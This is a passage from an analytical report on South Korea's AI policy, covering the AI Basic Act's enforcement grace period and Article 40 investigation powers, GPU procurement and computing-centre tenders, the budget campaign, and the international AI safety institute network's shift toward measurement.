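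A week later the ministry presented a draft that delayed the fines administratively, without waiting for the Assembly. More than 80 outside experts had worked on the rules over 74 meetings. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that an official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations", in language similar to Yoo's, and that a company that met a similar duty under another law would not have to meet it twice. In November the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) set the grace period at a minimum of one year.

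The Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026. During the grace period, the ministry not only delayed fines but also suspended nearly all investigations and the orders that could follow from them. It opened a support desk where companies can get confidential advice, even anonymously, according to Digital Today. Industry had asked for a grace period of two to three years, and the ministry granted at least one year, with no fixed end date.

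### A rival's false complaint

Article 40 alarmed small companies more than any other provision. Park Jun-tae of the ruling People Power Party had objected in the judiciary committee that the clause was a late addition, absent from the original bills. For example, suppose a start-up with six employees sells a tool for making advertising videos, and a rival falsely tells the ministry that the videos carry no AI label.

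Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate if it discovers or suspects a violation, or if it receives a report or complaint. Officials can visit the company's office and examine its books and documents. A rival that files a complaint need not prove anything first. If the labels turn out to be in place, the ministry issues no order or fine, but the start-up has still spent days or weeks on the case instead of on its product. One founder's representative told the ministry that the process alone could destroy a company without a legal team.

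Yoo addressed this case at the briefing on 23 December 2024. He said that honest reports were necessary but many were malicious, and that investigating every one could badly hurt businesses, "so we will not do that". The Act permitted this promise because it allows investigations without requiring them. But Yoo did not explain how officials would recognise a malicious complaint before looking into it. In April 2025 the ministry told start-ups that the decree might contain exceptions. They replied that exceptions without criteria would leave everything to the official in charge. In October the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, was still asking for clarity on the investigative powers. BSA's comments on the draft decree (2025) restated its unresolved concerns in December.

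For now, the start-up is safe from investigation until at least late January 2027. During the grace period the ministry will investigate only extreme cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights, and a missing label on an advertisement does not qualify. This is more protection than Yoo offered, but it also covers companies that really do leave out their labels, so in most cases the honest reports that Yoo called necessary will not lead to an investigation. The protection also depends on the ministry's decision not to investigate. Once the grace period ends, a complaint will again be enough to justify an investigation unless the rules prevent it.

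Yoo's promise could not bind Bae either, because it was only a remark to reporters and the Act gives the power to the ministry, whoever runs it. A clear exception in the decree would be firmer, because officials would have to follow it until the government rewrote it. The strongest protection would be a sentence in Article 40 requiring some evidence before an inspection, because only the Assembly could add or remove it. Bae went further than Yoo had promised, but a future minister could choose differently.

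### Amendments and the evidence so far

The Assembly passed a set of amendments on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. Some came into force on 22 January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. Most of them promote AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy goods or services, a state venture fund can back AI start-ups, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with government support. People who have difficulty using AI also get a say in policy and can receive help with the cost of AI. Under the decree, this group includes older people, disabled people, job-seekers and farmers.

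More fundamental changes may follow. Under the government's AI Action Plan, finalized in February 2026, the ministry is to fix structural faults in the Act. The proposals that Sangchul Park helped draft served as a model for that part of the plan. Edaily reported that companies were still raising the criteria for high-impact AI as an issue in July 2026, six months after the law took effect.

There is little evidence that the Act has burdened companies. The Startup Alliance reported in December 2025 that start-ups were poorly prepared for it, and companies told Digital Today in January that they could not tell who was covered. Dealing with these problems takes time and legal advice, but they fall well short of showing that the Act has held back Korean AI. Such an effect would be surprising while the fines are suspended.

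Evidence of harm from weak rules is also hard to find, partly because people rarely see the AI at work in hiring, welfare or lending. Jang makes this point in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, and adds that the damage may still look fragmented. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. The ministry could find out by investigating, but during the grace period it will investigate only after something has gone badly wrong.

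## Catching up in AI and cooperating on safety

Yoo promised light rules but also demanded speed. On 26 September 2024, President Yoon launched the National AI Committee and set the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, while Yoo outlined a national AI strategy, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). Yoon also announced a National AI Computing Center, which the state and private companies would fund jointly. The government planned to invest up to 2 trillion won (about $1.4 billion) in it by 2030.

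A month later Yoo told lawmakers that "2030 is too slow" and that investment should begin within two years, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Yoo Sang-im "AI Computing Center Construction Strategy, 2030 Is Too Late"*. He was answering Lee Jeong-heon, the Democratic Party lawmaker who later criticised the safety institute's small staff. Lee complained that the budget for a programme giving companies access to computing power had fallen from 32.5 billion won in 2022 to 13.2 billion in 2024. On speed, at least, the opposition was pressing for what Yoo already wanted.

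In November the government called this a "golden time" for investing in AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Aiming to Become a Top 3 AI Powerhouse*. Koreans use the phrase for the short period in which doctors can still save an emergency patient. In AI policy, its length has varied. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, the lawyer Jang Jun-young said it was the eleven months left before the AI Basic Act took effect, Asia Economy reported. In June 2026 Yoo's successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, said it was the next three years, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Science ministry vows quadrillion-won investment in AI data centers*. A month later Bae told data-centre companies it was three to five years, Money Today reported. The goals differed somewhat each time, and being early may still matter, but the deadline has kept moving back, so it is a poor guide to how fast the state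 has to spend.

### How far behind?

Yoo's main figure for the gap came from a March 2024 survey by the Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, a public body that manages research funding. In the survey, South Korea trailed the United States by 1.3 years, while Japan trailed it by 1.5, Europe by 1.0 and China by 0.9. The Asia Business Daily's headline *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe"* wrongly gave Europe's distance from the United States as South Korea's distance from Europe, which was only about 0.3 years.

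Any single number for a whole country's technology is rough. In November 2025 Microsoft put LG's Exaone 4.0 only 5.9 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and South Korea ahead of Europe, according to KMJournal. That doesn't mean the gap had halved since the earlier survey, because Microsoft compared test scores of leading models, while the survey tried to cover AI technology in general. The investment figures were less encouraging. Lee Gyu-lee (2025), in *Korea shows sluggish progress in AI development*, cited Stanford University's annual AI Index, which put private investment in Korean AI at $1.33 billion in 2024. The country fell from ninth to eleventh in the world, behind Sweden and Austria.

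Yoo's better evidence about chips was a comparison of two training runs, in a government plan for AI computing that he submitted to the National AI Committee on 20 February 2025. An American company, evidently Meta, had trained a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, then Nvidia's standard chip for training AI models. A Korean company, evidently LG, had needed 120 days on 512 H100s to train a model with 32 billion parameters. At that pace a team can finish only three such runs a year, so a mistake can set it back by months.

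### 30,000 GPUs, and why DeepSeek did not change the number

The ministry's original target was 30,000 GPUs by 2030. At a briefing on 4 February 2025, Yoo asked for about 15,000 that year and all 30,000 by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Securing 15,000 GPUs Within This Year"*. He said the faster schedule only brought planned spending forward and that 1 trillion won for AI was reasonable in a national budget of 677 trillion.

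Yoo argued that public money was needed because American giants could spend trillions of won on chips and Korean companies could not. The state therefore had to act as a "catalyst" and draw in private money. He was less convincing on the number of chips. When a reporter asked for the scientific basis of the 30,000 figure, Yoo replied that ChatGPT had reportedly needed 15,000 and that South Korea would probably need about twice as many, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Must Secure 15,000 GPUs Within the Year"*. This was a guess, since the right number depends on the size of the models, the generation of the chips and how many teams share them.

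The February plan was smaller and more careful. It assumed that a company needs 2,000 H100s for six months to build its own model, so 10,000 could serve five companies at a time, or ten a year, for roughly 0.8 trillion won. The government would get those 10,000 in 2025 and another 8,000 for a national supercomputer by mid-2026.

By then there was an obvious objection that South Korea might need cleverer methods more than it needed chips. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong model that it said it had developed with only 2,000 H800s, a weakened version of the H100 that complied with American export controls.

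Yoo disagreed. He said that DeepSeek had encouraged Korean start-ups but had not fundamentally changed the field. About ten Korean models could potentially do something similar, he said, although they were still more than 10 percent less accurate. Cheaper methods would set off fierce competition to build new models, and Korean companies would need computing power to take part. According to the plan, all of South Korea had 1,961 H100s in 2023, about as many chips as DeepSeek alone had used, despite its reputation for frugality.

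That is a good answer, since those 1,961 chips had many owners and developers usually run many failed experiments before a successful one. But DeepSeek had done better with a number of chips that South Korea could have assembled, which suggests that chips were only part of the problem. One technology chief whom officials consulted pointed to China's engineers. According to the plan, South Korea produced about 2 percent of the top fifth of the world's AI researchers, and China produced 47 percent. A new PhD could earn about 414 million won a year at a Korean company and three times that at a foreign one. Some researchers might stay for better machines, but the pay gap would remain.

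### The budget campaign and what it bought

The money for 2025 had to come from a supplementary budget, which needed the opposition's votes. On 16 March Yoo told the broadcaster KBS that the uncertainty was "very frustrating", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and ICT*. On 7 April he said there was almost no chance of getting GPUs that year without the extra budget. He warned that losing nine months would put the country three years behind and make it almost impossible to catch up by 2030. Yoo did not explain how a nine-month delay would become a three-year one, which would be more than twice the gap with the United States in the survey he cited.

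At the same briefing, Yoo, who expected to leave after the presidential election, urged the next government to raise the ministry to deputy prime minister level, Asia Economy reported. He opposed creating a separate AI ministry. By October 2025 Bae was both science minister and deputy prime minister, according to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025), and still in charge of AI. The new government had done what Yoo recommended, though probably not mainly because a minister appointed by Yoon had advised it. The higher rank should help the ministry coordinate the other ministries.

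The supplementary budget came through in May 2025, with 1.46 trillion won for GPUs. The ministry chose three cloud companies to buy and run them, and announced the result in July. OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) gives the division:

| Company | GPUs | Of these, for government projects |
|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 |
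| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 |

The companies keep the rest for their own operations. The total of about 13,000 was close to the 15,000 Yoo had wanted. More than three quarters were B200s, which are newer and faster than H200s. According to Maeil Business Newspaper, the ministry had first planned to buy more H200s than Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. The companies expected to start services only towards the end of 2025, so users would still go without the chips for most of that year.

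Spending then grew far beyond anything Yoo had asked for. The government set aside 9.9 trillion won for AI in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). By then, Bae was aiming for 200,000 GPUs within five years.

### A computing centre with no bidders

The National AI Computing Center was a harder test of whether public money would attract private money, because companies had to risk their own. The state would hold 51 percent of the company that built and ran the centre, and private investors 49. The first tender closed in May 2025 with no applicants, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. Some companies were waiting for the presidential election, and others disliked the terms. The ministry reopened the tender on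 2 June under the same conditions, and by 13 June it again had no bids. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* attributed this to heavy liability and doubtful profits.

In September, Bae's ministry cut the state's share to below 30 percent and dropped both a put option (normally a right to make a partner buy one's shares) and a requirement to use Korean AI chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea $1.4bn AI compute project set to make progress* that a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, was the only bidder under the new terms.

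Builders had broken ground by early August 2026, within the two years that Yoo gave in October 2024, but the centre will open later than the 2027 date in his February plan, which The Korea Times (2025) reported. Its operators told Money Today that the figure of 15,000 GPUs by 2028 is a target and that they have not decided which chips to buy. The concession on chips also set back Yoo's aim of using Korean designs alongside Nvidia's. His plan was for Korean designs to make up half of the centre's AI chips by 2030.

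Private money has since come in on a much larger scale. In July 2026 Naver announced a $10 billion expansion of its data centre in Sejong, with up to $9 billion from the investment company Brookfield and $1 billion from Nvidia, according to AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory*. Naver had received government GPUs a year earlier, which fits Yoo's theory. But investors were putting money into data centres all over the world by then, so much of this money might have come without the state's help.

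### Paris and the leadership bid

On the day of the GPU briefing, Yoo also announced that South Korea would offer to lead the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*). He would make the proposal at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The bid made some sense, since the network grew out of the Seoul summit and the United States, which chaired it, had just changed government. Its members were also due to choose a vice-chair in Paris. However, the Korean institute was ten weeks old, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan were leading the network's joint tests.

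The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* describes Yoo's speech and his meetings with American, EU and Singaporean officials but does not mention the bid. If he made the offer, the network did not take it up. Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute describe the leadership as undecided from the Paris summit until July.

Yoo's speech was about electricity. He said that AI systems already used about as much power as a whole country and that their consumption might grow tenfold. He offered South Korea's planned low-power AI chips, which the country also hoped to sell, as part of the solution. AI's power consumption is a real problem, but it is quite different from the dangers that ministers had listed in Seoul.

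The summit as a whole had moved in the same direction. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. Sixty countries, including China, backed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States, which chaired the safety network, and the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, did not.

People drew opposite lessons from this. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, criticised the meeting for turning to "boosterism" while the risks remained. On KBS in March, Yoo said that countries that had concentrated on regulation were now investing, citing 300 trillion won from the EU and 163 trillion in France. He saw this as a reason to pass the supplementary budget. He was right that other countries were investing, but their spending doesn't show whether the risks discussed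 in Seoul had become smaller.

### What became of the network

The network of AI safety institutes survived the uncertainty surrounding it. In *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*, Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported that Kim Myuhng-joo, the Korean institute's director, acknowledged ten days after the Paris summit that the uncertainty might last for months, but said the members had held all their planned events there. The members met again in Vancouver in July and agreed to continue working together, with the British due to take over the leadership after November. Some members blocked a proposal to rename the group, Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*.

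That resistance lasted less than five months. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator and South Korea still a member, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In Choonsik Yoo's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025), Kim said the new name reflected a need to realign priorities as AI advanced.

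The loss of the word "safety" matters less than it may seem, because the members' joint work was already mostly measurement. In their second joint exercise, for example, they tested two models in ten languages and found that scoring was partly subjective, translations were imperfect and automatic grading had limits. Such testing is useful to South Korea because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Korean. Governments can also share this work while disagreeing about regulation, but it gives the network no say over what companies release.

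### Does safety work help a country catch up?

Yoo saw no conflict between catching up in AI and cooperating on safety. One Korean AI executive made a commercial argument for this view to the officials preparing the February plan, saying that DeepSeek's weakness was reliability, that Korean companies could build reliable models, and that buyers outside the United States would be interested. The plan also proposed that South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and others recognise one another's safety evaluations, which would help exporters in much the same way as the arrangement Kim had discussed with European officials.

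The government budgeted little for this idea. The same plan allotted 3.6 billion won for 2025 to the institute's international work, listed under "disasters and safety", the sixth of seven fields for pilot projects. AI for security cameras, in the same field, got 4.7 billion. The 13,000 GPUs the government then bought cost about 400 times as much as the institute's international work. Chips are expensive and test teams are small, so the sums would naturally differ, and the government also funded research on trustworthy AI elsewhere. Even so, the institute's whole budget for 2026, 8.9 billion won, was less than a thousandth of the government's AI spending that year.

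The plan also included a seven-year project of about 930 billion won to develop artificial general intelligence, defined as AI with the abilities of a skilled adult. Part of the work would be on systems that remember and learn autonomously. The project added to what the institute had to study, because its list of risks includes loss of control over AI.

In South Korea, the sums spent on safety and development were too unequal for the two to compete for money, as critics of the race usually fear. One percent of the GPUs that the government reserved for its own projects would be about 100, or a dozen servers of the usual size, while the institute had five. Giving the institute that share would have made almost no difference to the companies building models. The ministry could also have made testing before release a condition of receiving state GPUs. Both measures were compatible with Yoo's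 wish to catch up quickly. Safety lacked attention; Yoo's public appeals for more money in March and April 2025 were about GPUs.
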